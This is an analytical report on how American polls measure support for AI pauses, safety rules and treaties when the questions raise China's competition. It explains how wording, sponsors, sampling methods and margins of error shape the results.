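# American polls on AI treaties, pauses and safety rules when China is part of the question

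## What the polls ask and how to read them

Since the spring of 2023, American pollsters have asked the public whether the United States should slow the development of artificial intelligence, pause it, ban its most powerful forms, put it under safety rules or sign international agreements to limit it. Many of their questions suggest that China, the main US rival in AI, may take the lead, would accept the same limits, or would break them. The answers seem to conflict at first. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that in a single Gallup survey about eight in ten adults wanted to keep safety rules even if that meant slower development, and about eight in ten also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. To interpret such results, a reader needs to know exactly what the pollster asked, who was surveyed,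 and who commissioned the poll.

A one-sided limit is a pause, slowdown or safety rule that binds the United States whatever other countries do. A two-sided limit also binds China, by treaty or shared rules. A voter can favour one and reject the other, so if a pollster doesn't specify which one they mean, the answers will mix opinions on both.

### How China came into the question

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak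 signed.

Within about two weeks of the call for a pause, Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, told an Australian newspaper that he opposed it "because it will simply benefit China", as Prakash (2023) quotes him in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*. The signatories had asked for a two-sided pause, so Schmidt's objection has force only if Chinese laboratories carry on. The dispute was therefore partly about what China would do from the start, and neither side could show what that would be.

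The argument that regulation risks the American lead in AI has become standard in Washington. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan opposes government regulation on the ground that it would keep the United States from dominating the field. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, names President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and former White House AI adviser David Sacks among those who have made this argument. Pollsters wanted to know whether voters agree.

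### Five policies, three conditions

A slowdown is the vaguest of the policies. In *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024), America's New Majority Project asked voters to choose between policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" and policies that limit its development, without saying what the limits were. A pause is more specific. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults about a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development", after a sentence describing the open letter and its signatories' fears.

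A ban goes further. The version in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) would bar systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. The same survey defined domestic safety rules as requiring companies to build in guardrails against extreme risks, such as the use of AI to make bioweapons. Gallup asked only about "rules for AI safety and data security" without exploring which ones.

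International agreements are harder to pin down because pollsters have asked about quite different kinds. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers a treaty, enforced by an international agency, against lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI to fire without human control. The AI Policy Institute asked about coordinating safety standards with allies. Support for either is weak evidence of support for a deal with China to stop building more powerful AI.

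Pollsters can attach three conditions about China to any of these policies. The sample questions below are illustrations, not wording from real polls.

In the first kind of question, China gains the lead. A made-up example is "Would you support a pause on advanced AI in the United States even if it meant that China took the lead?" This is a trade-off question, which states a downside of the policy. Real versions differ in how certain they make that downside. America's New Majority Project told voters that slowing AI at home "could lead to" Chinese leadership, then asked whether rapid development at home or China taking the lead was the greater risk to Americans' safety. The answers show which risk voters fear more, but a voter who fears China more may still want limits on AI.

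The second condition is that the limits bind China too. An illustrative question would be, "Would you support an agreement under which the United States and China both stopped building AI systems more powerful than today's?" Some questions leave this unclear. In 2023, YouGov mentioned in its preamble that the letter's signatories wanted a pause "world-wide", but did not repeat the word in the question itself, so some respondents may have pictured a global pause and others an American one.

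The third is that China does not comply, meaning that it signs a limit and then breaks it. A pollster might ask, "Suppose the United States and China agree to limit AI, and China secretly breaks the agreement. Should the United States keep to the limits?" Pollsters have more often asked an easier question, whether people trust China. America's New Majority Project asked how much trust voters had in the Chinese Communist Party to comply with potential agreements. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports on whether people trust China to regulate AI effectively, which is not about keeping promises to other countries. A person who expects cheating may want no treaty, or may want one with verification (inspection or monitoring that would show whether China is complying), and a trust question does not distinguish between these views.

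Another common type of question asks about the U.S. lead in AI without weighing it against a limit on AI. Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June 2026 how important it is for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Respondents did not have to choose between the lead and anything else, so a "very important" answer does not show what they would give up for it.

### Who asks

Six pollsters and sponsors account for much of the evidence:

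- Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation, surveys adults and publishes its questions, results and methods.
- Gallup, one of the oldest polling firms, ran its AI survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an organisation that works to strengthen American competitiveness in AI. Its chair, as PYMNTS (2023) noted, is Eric Schmidt.
- YouGov is a commercial firm whose members, in its own description, "take surveys and earn points" (YouGov (2023) puts the invitation on its poll pages).
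- The AI Policy Institute is a research group that writes its own questionnaires on AI and addresses the results to policymakers, the media and the public.
- The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gives respondents a briefing and arguments for and against each proposal, which experts from each side have reviewed, before it asks for a decision.
- America's New Majority Project had McLaughlin & Associates survey 2,000 registered voters in May 2024 together with Gingrich360, the company of the former Republican Speaker Newt Gingrich.

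Several of the organizations behind these polls have a stake in the answers. The chair of Gallup's partner had publicly opposed a pause because of China. America's New Majority Project put "the Chinese Threat" in the title of its poll. In its web summary, it gave advice on how to use the data and noted that the threat of Chinese leadership "can soften support for restrictions". The AI Policy Institute offered a choice that would be easy for most people, between mandatory standards that would prevent bioweapons and a no-regulation option that left users with all responsibility for illegal acts.

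A poll can be accurate even when its sponsor has a stake in the result. But a finding that goes against the sponsor's interest deserves more credit than one that suits it, because the sponsor had no reason to tilt the wording that way. For example, Gallup's partner published a large majority for keeping safety rules, and America's New Majority Project reported that only a minority favored rapid development, even after its questions about China.

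### Who answers

Pollsters find respondents in two main ways. For a probability panel, they draw addresses or households at random and invite their residents, which gives nearly every adult a chance of selection. Pew's American Trends Panel and the Gallup Panel work this way. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers recruited through advertisements, reward sites or sign-up pages. The pollster then weights the answers, counting some people more heavily than others until the sample matches the population on traits such as age, education and past vote. YouGov, the AI Policy Institute and the Maryland program all use opt-in panels.

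Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports a 2021 test of three opt-in samples and three probability-based panels. Researchers gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 adults and compared the answers with 28 benchmarks, mostly from federal surveys. The probability-based panels missed the benchmarks by 2.6 points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Part of the error came from people who tend to answer yes whatever the question. Among opt-in respondents, 8% answered yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1 or 2% on the probability-based panels. The figure was 15% for opt-in respondents under 30. If such people behave the same way in AI polls, they will inflate agreement with whatever the pollster proposes, especially among young adults.

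Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, argue that readers can no longer learn much from the type of sample a poll uses. Only about 2 or 3 in 100 people invited by the most rigorous pollsters now take the survey, and those few may differ from the rest in ways that weighting cannot correct. They also object that Pew's opt-in samples used simple quotas, and that two of the three drew on marketplaces that pool many panels. Both men work for Verasight, which does both kinds of sampling, so they too have an interest, but their point about response rates is fair.

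Langer's *Opt-in Online Research* (2026) adds to the case against opt-in panels. It collects examples of fraud and of bots posing as respondents, and cites YouGov's admission that fraudulent answers in a 2024 study of churchgoing made "a few points difference to the key result". Langer also complains that marketplaces such as Cint list hundreds of panels without details of how they were built. The AI Policy Institute drew its 2026 sample from Cint, and the Maryland program used it as one of three named suppliers. Given this evidence, it seems reasonable to allow for five or six points of error in an opt-in result, on top of chance error. An error that large could easily erase a narrow lead, but would make little difference to an 80-to-9 split.

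Polls also differ in whom they survey. Pew, Gallup, YouGov and the Maryland program surveyed adults. Change Research, which produced Swartz's figures, and America's New Majority Project surveyed registered voters. The AI Policy Institute surveyed likely voters, a group the pollster defines by predicting who will vote. These differences alone may explain a gap between two polls.

### What the format does to the answer

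In a support-or-oppose question, respondents judge one proposal by itself. In a forced choice, they pick between two stated options, usually with "not sure" allowed, and the result depends heavily on the alternative offered. In an AI Policy Institute survey, a temporary ban on more powerful AI won 63% against no regulation but 21% against mandatory standards, so quoting either figure as "support for a ban" would mislead.

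A forced choice can also combine separate issues. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News question offering a choice between a careful approach to managing risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. "Careful" is an attractive word, and the question has no option for people who want both careful development and an American lead.

Two polls are hard to compare if only one of them offered a "don't know" option. In the America's New Majority Project poll, 43% called Chinese leadership the greater risk, 36% named rapid development at home, and 22% did not know. Without the people who did not know, the 43% becomes a 54% majority.

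Pollsters use two designs to test whether mentioning China changes answers. In a before-and-after question, they ask the same people the same thing twice, with an argument or a fact in between, as America's New Majority Project did. The weakness of this design is that respondents may guess why they were shown the argument or fact. In a split-sample experiment, randomly chosen groups get different wordings, so a difference in answers can be attributed to the wording. YouGov tried three versions of its pause question on separate groups later in April 2023, and support stayed between 58% and 61%. Because the groups come from the same panel, comparing them cancels out much of the panel's bias, which makes this the most trustworthy use of opt-in respondents.

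### How big a difference has to be

The margin of error describes how far a result may stray from the true figure because the pollster interviewed a sample and not everyone. For a share *p* among *n* people, at the usual 95% confidence level, it is

margin = 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

With *p* at 0.5 and *n* at 1,000 this comes to 3.1 points. Many readers apply that figure to the gap between two polls, which is a mistake, since both polls carry error. Franklin (2002), in *The ‘Margin of Error’ for Differences in Polls*, gives the formula for two independent samples:

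margin of the difference = 1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) / *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) / *n*₂ )

If two polls of 1,000 people each have results near 50%, each term under the root is 0.25 / 1,000, or 0.00025. The two terms add up to 0.0005, whose square root is about 0.0224. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives about 0.044, so only a gap of more than about 4.4 points between the polls is a reliable difference. A shift from 50% to 54% could be chance.

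Weighting a sample usually widens its margin of error, by an amount that depends on the design effect. In an example from Langer Research Associates' *MoE Machine*, a design effect of 1.5 makes a sample of 1,000 equivalent to 667 interviews and raises its margin from 3.1 points to 3.8. The margin for the difference between two such samples rises from 4.4 points to about 5.4. Some pollsters include the design effect in the margins they report and some do not. The AI Policy Institute reports ±4.2 points for 1,007 people, where the formula without a design effect gives ±3.1, which implies a design effect of roughly 1.85. America's New Majority Project reports ±2.2 for 2,000 voters, which matches the formula without a design effect.

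A lead within one question needs a third calculation, because a respondent who picks one option cannot pick the other. Franklin's version is

margin of the lead = 1.96 × √( ( *p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² ) / *n* )

The seven-point lead in the 43-to-36 result above has a margin of error of 3.9 points, so it is probably not due to chance. Margins are larger for subgroups. The AI Policy Institute's poll included about 339 Republicans, and a gap of less than 7.5 points between two groups of that size may be due to chance, even before accounting for weighting.

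Strictly, this arithmetic applies only to probability samples. AAPOR, the pollsters' professional association, says in *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) that the margin of sampling error does not apply to opt-in polls, though the pollsters who run them publish one anyway. For those polls, the formulas are best treated as giving a minimum for the error. No margin of error covers the effect of wording. If one poll names China and another does not, a ten-point gap between them may be real and still have nothing to do with China, because the two also differ in panel, population and format. A split-sample experiment avoids this problem, but a survey of 1,000 split into halves can reliably detect only differences of about 6.2 points or more.

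## The case that Americans want AI limited even if China gains

Some people who run these polls think voters have heard the argument about China and rejected it. Daniel Colson, co-founder and executive director of the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), told TIME in mid-2024 that voters did not regard stopping AI development as an option, but that "giving industry free rein is also seen as risky". He thinks they want a "third way", in which companies keep building AI under guardrails. Swartz, head of product at the polling firm Change Research, goes further, because his firm asked voters to weigh rules at home against a Chinese lead. He accepts that voters want America to stay ahead, but writes that "when voters have to choose between those two priorities, most choose safety".

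Americans can worry about China and still favor limits on AI, as long as they want limits more than they want the lead. One plausible reason they might is that many of them distrust the people asking for less regulation. In a July 2023 poll that AIPI commissioned, described in Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants*, 82% of voters said they did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of adults have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. To someone who distrusts a company, its warning that China will win unless Washington leaves it alone sounds like lobbying. Colson made a similar point about a December 2023 survey in the AI Policy Institute's *Voters Support Bringing EU-Style AI Regulations to the US*, writing that the public "isn't convinced by what the tech companies have been selling".

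Many voters also expect AI to make their lives worse. In February 2026, Change Research asked 1,741 registered voters how different AI would make their lives within five years, and 70% said somewhat or very different. Of that 70%, according to Swartz, 43% expected a change for the worse and 25% a change for the better. Those who expect harm have less reason to race China to develop AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, who could not see why the country had no better answer to China than "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

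### Slowing down and pausing, with China left out

YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) from 18 to 21 July 2023, asking whether they would rather slow down or speed up AI development. AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* reports that 72% chose slowing down and 8% chose speeding up. TIME later printed the first figure as 82%, but Axios also has 72%. When AIPI asked a longer version of the question, 72% still wanted to slow down and 15% wanted to speed up, according to the Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. The extra detail seems to have moved some undecided people towards speeding up without reducing overall support for slowing down.

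Vox presented the 72% as the public's reply to the industry. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had argued that Americans would be foolish to slow his company down, and Brad Smith of Microsoft had warned that China would race ahead. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said the results pointed to "a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion". Clark's more modest conclusion is safer. The voters said they wanted AI to go more slowly, but the question did not include Smith's warning, so their answers can't show that they had considered and rejected it.

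Pollsters had asked about a pause a few months earlier, after the open letter of March 2023. In each of YouGov's three versions of the question, around 60% supported a pause and 19% to 23% opposed one. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group, suspected that the wording had raised support. In one version, YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 adults in April 2023, telling them that "some" technology leaders had signed and that others disagreed. It estimated that 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed one, 20% were neutral and 4% did not know.

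Part of the drop between the two polls may come from a difference in samples rather than wording. Rethink Priorities recruited volunteers through Prolific, an online pool, and then used a statistical model to estimate what the whole adult population would say. YouGov had also included a short statement of opposition in one version of its question and still found 60% in favor and 21% opposed. The more neutral question is still the better guide, and twice as many people backed a pause as opposed it in that poll.

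Support was higher two years later. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% of 1,509 adults favoured a temporary pause (36% strongly), 16% opposed it and 17% were not sure. Verasight described the pause as covering AI systems "that can outperform humans at most tasks" and lasting until stronger regulations were in place, so a respondent could support it as a way of getting the regulations. The question also began "Some experts have proposed" without mentioning any who disagreed, and Rethink Priorities' experience suggests that this may have added a few points. Verasight did not say whether other countries would pause as well.

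These numbers also depend on whether people can answer that the present pace is fine. The Sentience Institute's 2023 survey offered that option, and 49% said AI development was too fast, 30% said the pace was fine, 2.5% said it was too slow and 19% were uncertain. The Los Angeles Times report covers an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, which also offered a middle answer. In that poll, 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

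The AI Policy Institute's own data show how much leaving out a middle option can raise support for slowing AI. Its *AIPI Survey* asked 1,053 people whether it would be a good thing if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed". Half agreed, 33% disagreed and 17% were not sure. A few questions later, the same people were asked whether progress should be faster or slower, with no third option, and 83% said slower. Part of that 33-point difference makes sense because "slower" asks for less than "stopped or significantly slowed", but some of it must come from people who were content or undecided and had to choose. Figures of 72% and above are therefore at the top of the range. When the question doesn't force a choice, between half and two-thirds of Americans want AI to slow down, and few want it to speed up.

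Many of these opinions may be lightly held. Rethink Priorities estimated that in April 2023, 72% of Americans worried little or not at all about the effects of AI in their daily lives. Its researchers said more work was needed to be sure that such polls measure real attitudes "rather than pseudo-opinions". Preferences formed on the spot may change as soon as people hear about a drawback, so the trade-off questions, which include one, are more important evidence.

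### When the cost is slower AI

Gallup's 2025 question is the most even-handed of these. Gallup asked a nationally representative sample of adults whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing those rules. Vigers and Lall report that 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure. The result deserves considerable weight because it ran against the leanings of Gallup's partner.

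Since 79% of the same respondents also thought it important for America to have more advanced AI than others, at least 59% must hold both views (80 plus 79, minus 100). So most respondents did not see safety rules as giving up the lead. This matches Swartz's claim that voters have both priorities, but Gallup asked respondents to choose between rules and speed, not between rules and the lead.

Whether slower AI development would leave the United States behind depends on where it stands now, and Gallup's respondents disagreed about that. Some 34% thought the country was keeping pace with others, 22% that it was falling behind and 12% that it was moving ahead, while 32% were unsure. Respondents who think that America has time to spare, or that its rivals will be slow too, give up little by choosing the rules. The word "maintain" also tilts the question slightly toward the rules. It implies that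 they already exist, although Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, and so makes dropping them sound like a loss.

Quinnipiac University, whose polling institute has no campaign to run on AI, got an even larger majority in September 2026. In its survey, 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. The pollsters then offered four views of what American AI companies should do:

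- 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.
- 47% wanted them to slow down.
- 14% wanted them to continue at the current pace.
- 5% wanted them to go faster.

The last two figures come from El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic-language news report on the poll. It adds that 81% thought safety should come before staying ahead in the innovation race. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that in a Quinnipiac poll released the same week, nearly three-quarters of voters said they were more likely to vote for a candidate who supported stricter guardrails. Tim Malloy, Quinnipiac's polling analyst, told the station that voters put safety above innovation.

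Malloy refers to "innovation", and El Balad describes a race without naming the other competitors. The China figure came from a separate question, in which 69% called it important for the United States to keep competing with China on AI. By the same arithmetic as for Gallup, at least half of the respondents both put safety ahead of the innovation race and wanted to keep competing with China. The two answers conflict only if safety standards would make the United States lose the race to China, and the respondents may not believe that they would.

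In the October 2026 poll from the Associated Press and NORC, slightly fewer than half of adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to compete with China on AI. The 69% from Quinnipiac may be closer to that result than it looks if it includes people who said "somewhat important", as Quinnipiac's 91% for establishing guardrails does.

Fox News asked a similar question in May 2026. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that most registered voters put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation, and that 77% thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to deal with AI regulation. All of these polls agree, despite having different sponsors and methods. Together they are strong evidence that Americans would accept slower progress in return for safety rules, but they do not show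 how many would accept falling behind China.

### Careful or first

AIPI surveyed 1,040 Americans for TIME in late June 2024. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to AI over "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. On another question, 50% thought the US should use its lead in AI to prevent any country from building a powerful system, through safety limits and strict testing rules, while 23% preferred building powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage. The remaining 27% chose neither.

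TIME took the results to mean that voters doubt the case for racing ahead "unconstrained by domestic regulations", which is a fair description. The results don't show that voters would let China gain, because neither of the winning options involved that. AIPI had defined the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so someone whose chief worry was Beijing could choose it. The 50% option assumes an American advantage and uses it to hold back everyone else, including China, so voters who picked it may have been rejecting a race but were not agreeing to let China win.

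The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025), a January survey of 1,228 people, shows the same mixture of motives. Respondents chose between two ways for the United States to keep its lead over China. Export controls and security requirements, which would slow China down, won 45%. Subsidies and lighter regulation, which would speed America up, won 25%, and 30% were not sure. So even when the goal was to keep the lead, deregulation was the less popular option. This supports a narrower version of the case, that Americans do not believe they must choose between rules and the lead. It doesn't show which they would choose if they had to, and a respondent who favours export controls may have no view about limits on American companies.

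China can also serve as an argument for rules. In the same survey, AIPI told respondents that supporters of mandatory cybersecurity requirements for AI companies want to protect vital systems from foreign adversaries like China, while opponents call the requirements burdensome and say they will deter innovation. Respondents sided with the supporters by 64% to 15%, with 21% not sure. Much of the public support for limits on AI may therefore come from people who want to keep it out of Chinese hands, and their support would probably weaken if they thought a limit helped China.

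The Fox News poll of December 2025 had a better sample than AIPI's, and its sponsor does not campaign for caution. The pollsters drew 1,001 registered voters at random from a national voter file. Live interviewers spoke to about three-quarters of them, and the rest answered online. When asked what America's top priority on AI should be, 80% chose "Careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States" and 19% chose "Rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations" (Fox News, 2025).

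That is a wide margin for a question that mentions China, but the pollsters did not say that careful development would lose America its lead, and voters could easily assume that the country might stay ahead anyway. Fox News also seems not to have offered "don't know" as an answer, since only 1% gave it, whereas at least 20% chose "not sure" on every policy question in AIPI's January 2025 survey. Some of the 80% would probably have said they were not sure if they had seen the option.

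A few pollsters have measured support for AI safety and for beating China separately, then compared the two. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants limits on how AI companies use its members' work, commissioned such a survey in early 2026. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that support for guardrails and for copyright protection was higher than the share who thought it important for America to lead China in technology. The coalition has an interest in this result because its members stand to lose work to AI, but a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, which have no such interest, found the same order. About eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control as a highly important goal for the government, and competing with China came last among the six goals that the Los Angeles Times lists.

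Americans probably do put safety above competition. But rating goals one at a time doesn't require respondents to give up one for another, so a person who rates safety higher may still want both pursued fully.

### AIPI's interest in the answer

Much of the evidence for this case comes from polls by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which is not a neutral pollster. When it launched in 2023, it said the field lacked an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and that it would fill that role. It planned to channel public feeling about AI and "pressure lawmakers to take action", and its staff promised to argue for a cautious approach. AIPI was open about this, but its mission gives it a reason to word questions in ways that make caution look good.

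The wording of AIPI's January 2025 poll seems to have favored regulation, perhaps unintentionally. AIPI offered much the same choice as it would in 2026, between safety mandates and no regulation. Under the mandates, a company could release its most advanced models only after a government board had certified that it had accounted for extreme risks, such as the use of AI to create bioweapons and launch cyberattacks. The question listed no benefits of having no regulation. The mandates won by 73% to 7%, with 20% not sure. A supporter of light regulation would have mentioned new medicines, cheaper services or the race with China. That might have made the result closer, but it is hard to believe that it would have reversed it.

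AIPI replies that it has since tested for this. It says its June 2026 survey paired most options with their strongest objection and put several questions in more than one form. It also publishes its full wording, which some pollsters don't. The best defence, though, comes from other organisations' polls. Gallup got 80% for safety rules with a balanced question and a partner that leaned the other way, and Quinnipiac got 86% for independent standards. The majority holds when someone else writes the question, so AIPI's wording isn't producing it. AIPI's interest probably affects the size of the margin and the choice of what to ask. In the surveys described here, it did not ask people whether they would accept a Chinese lead in exchange for a limit.

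### When the cost is a Chinese lead

In March 2025, Change Research surveyed 2,299 registered voters, and a majority preferred stricter rules at home even if they made American companies less competitive globally. In April 2026 it surveyed another 2,702 and raised a more serious consequence, that stricter rules might mean ceding the lead in AI to China. A majority again chose the rules. Swartz's claim that most voters choose safety rests on these two surveys, and the 2026 result is the most direct evidence that Americans want AI limited even if China gains.

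Swartz gives no percentages for either question. Change Research keeps the detailed data in a portal that requires an account, and the public version reports only that a majority chose stricter rules, which could mean 51% or 75%. With 2,702 voters, the margin of error is about two points before any allowance for weighting, so a majority of 53% would probably be real, but it would be much weaker than Gallup's 80%. Without the percentages, readers can't tell how close the result is to Gallup's, or whether support fell between the two surveys, when the stated downside of stricter rules changed from less competitive companies to a Chinese lead. Swartz says that in March 2025 a majority also supported maintaining America's lead and slowing China's progress, and concludes that voters "are not indifferent to the competitive landscape".

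Two other pollsters have asked the public about a similar trade-off, and their results are closer. In March 2026, RMG Research surveyed 1,000 registered voters for Napolitan News Service (2026) and asked which was the bigger risk. In response, 43% chose "letting companies develop AI programs with limited government regulation", and 33% chose "imposing strict government regulations", with the warning that these "might allow countries like China to become the world leader". The other 24% chose neither. The ten-point lead probably isn't chance, since it exceeds its margin of error of about 5.4 points, but it is small compared with the others in this section, and 43% is not a majority.

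The second is a Politico poll from September 2026. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes its main findings. In the poll, 63% of respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down "and potentially fall behind" to reduce that risk. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac published its finding that 86% supported safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Both pollsters asked about a slowdown in the same month, when the news was full of warnings about AI, but only Politico also asked people to accept potentially falling behind.

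| Poll | Possible cost of choosing the limit | For the limit | For the alternative | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026, from the Quinnipiac University Poll | Slower AI development | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| Gallup, 2025, from Vigers and Lall | Slower AI development | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Fox News, December 2025, from Fox News | Less rapid progress, with no stated loss of the lead | 80% | 19% | 1% |
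| AIPI, June 2024, from TIME | Not racing to outpace China | 50% | 23% | 27% |
| Change Research, April 2026, from Swartz | Possibly ceding the lead to China | A majority | Not published | Not published |
| RMG Research, March 2026, from Napolitan News Service | China might become the world leader | 43% | 33% | 24% |
| Politico, September 2026, from Goddard | Potentially falling behind | Split | Split | Not given |

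The polls in the table differ in too many ways to be treated as an experiment. RMG Research asked which risk was bigger, not what the government should do, and "strict" regulation sounds less appealing than "safety" rules. Still, the largest majorities for limits come from questions in which limits would slow AI development, and support is smaller or unknown when the US would lose its lead. The claim that Americans would accept slower AI for the sake of safety is about as well supported as any in this field. The main evidence that they would accept a Chinese lead is a majority found by Change Research, which has not published the exact figure.

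In the RMG Research poll, more voters feared companies with "limited government regulation" than feared strict rules that might help China. When America's New Majority Project asked in May 2024 whether rapid AI development at home or Chinese leadership in AI was the greater risk, voters chose China by seven points. The polls were taken two years apart by different pollsters, so the wording may not fully explain the difference. But voters may find lightly regulated companies more alarming than rapid development, which would fit the low trust in AI companies that Quinnipiac found.

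## The case that Americans put staying ahead of China first

People who oppose strict AI rules argue that voters support caution when it seems to have no downside, but also want the United States to lead in AI and would choose the lead over caution. They give little weight to Gallup's finding that 80% favor safety rules, because Gallup warned respondents only that AI would develop more slowly, not that China might develop it first.

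In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Trump rejected the idea, saying America should lead the race, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). The White House's AI Action Plan sets the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". RAND, a nonprofit research institute, surveyed Americans on whether they see AI as a race the country must win. Its *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) calls the answer "a resounding yes" and adds that Americans appear to agree "that winning that race should be a top national priority".

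A more guarded version appears in Daniel Castro's foreword to *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research firm Public First. Castro, who directs the think tank Center for Data Innovation, wrote that America must stay at the frontier of AI development and lead in using the technology, under rules that foster "responsible innovation". He said policymakers had to build support for these plans, and did not claim that the public already agreed. He complained that the media regularly vilify AI and hoped that people would come round as they saw the benefits. He added that voters choose officials to make informed decisions in their long-term interest, as well as to represent their will. Castro's case could therefore stand even if polls went against it, unlike RAND's, which is a claim about what Americans think.

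For the claim to hold, Americans must value the lead more than the limits they would have to give up for it.

### How many people value the lead, and how much

RAND surveyed 2,000 adults from its American Life Panel in the spring of 2025, asking them to rate the importance of American world leadership in AI from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Of those surveyed, 72% gave it at least a 6, including 37% who gave it a 10. Another 13% chose 5 and 15% chose a lower number, and the average works out to about 7.3. RAND began the work on its own initiative and paid for it from its own income and philanthropic gifts, so no client had a stake in the result.

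In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults a similar question, with answer choices in words instead of numbers. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 43% called it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% called it not too or not at all important. In the detailed results, 22% chose "extremely" and 21% chose "very" (Pew Research Center, 2026).

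Most of the drop from RAND's 72% to Pew's 43% in little more than a year probably comes from the different scales. A 6 out of 10 is a mild answer, and someone who gave RAND a 6 or a 7 might well have told Pew "somewhat important". Adding Pew's "somewhat" group to the 43% gives 77%, close to RAND's 72%. About 56% of RAND's respondents gave an 8 or higher. So roughly three-quarters of Americans care at least a little about leading in AI, and somewhere between four in ten and a little over half care a lot.

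The Associated Press and NORC asked about China by name in September 2026, and slightly fewer than half of adults rated competing with it highly, similar to Pew's 43%. About eight in ten rated protecting workers highly, as Labow reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Promoting innovation, which about half rated highly according to the Los Angeles Times, also came out slightly ahead of competing with China.

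This finding casts doubt on RAND's phrase "a top national priority". Respondents could have rated every goal highly, so their lower ratings for staying ahead of China mean that they cared about it less than jobs or safety. RAND asked only about leadership, so its respondents couldn't say whether anything mattered more.

The industry's own polling has the same limit. TechNet, a technology industry group, surveyed 4,005 adults with the polling firm Morning Consult in November 2024. Axios reported that three in five expected AI to improve the country's ability to compete with others, but someone can expect this and still want strict rules. In the same survey, 62% wanted AI companies and the government to join forces on "responsible AI development".

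### Worry about a Chinese lead

RAND also asked how concerned people would be if China became the world leader in AI. The answers were close to those on American leadership, with 72% rating their concern at 6 or higher and 38% rating it at 10.

The researchers then compared both sets of answers with how familiar people said they were with AI applications such as ChatGPT and self-driving cars. After allowing for sex, education and age, people who felt more familiar with AI placed more importance on American leadership, but their concern about China did not reliably differ from other people's. RAND concluded that the worry about China comes from a broader sense of rivalry and has little to do with AI itself. One Public First respondent wrote "Don't want China ahead in anything" when asked why he preferred staying at the frontier.

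This helps the case in one respect, because a worry that doesn't depend on knowing much about AI is unlikely to fade as people learn more. If familiarity with AI also makes people value leading in it, support for leading may grow as more people use chatbots. A single survey can't establish that familiarity has this effect, since enthusiasts may both learn more about AI and care more about who leads in it.

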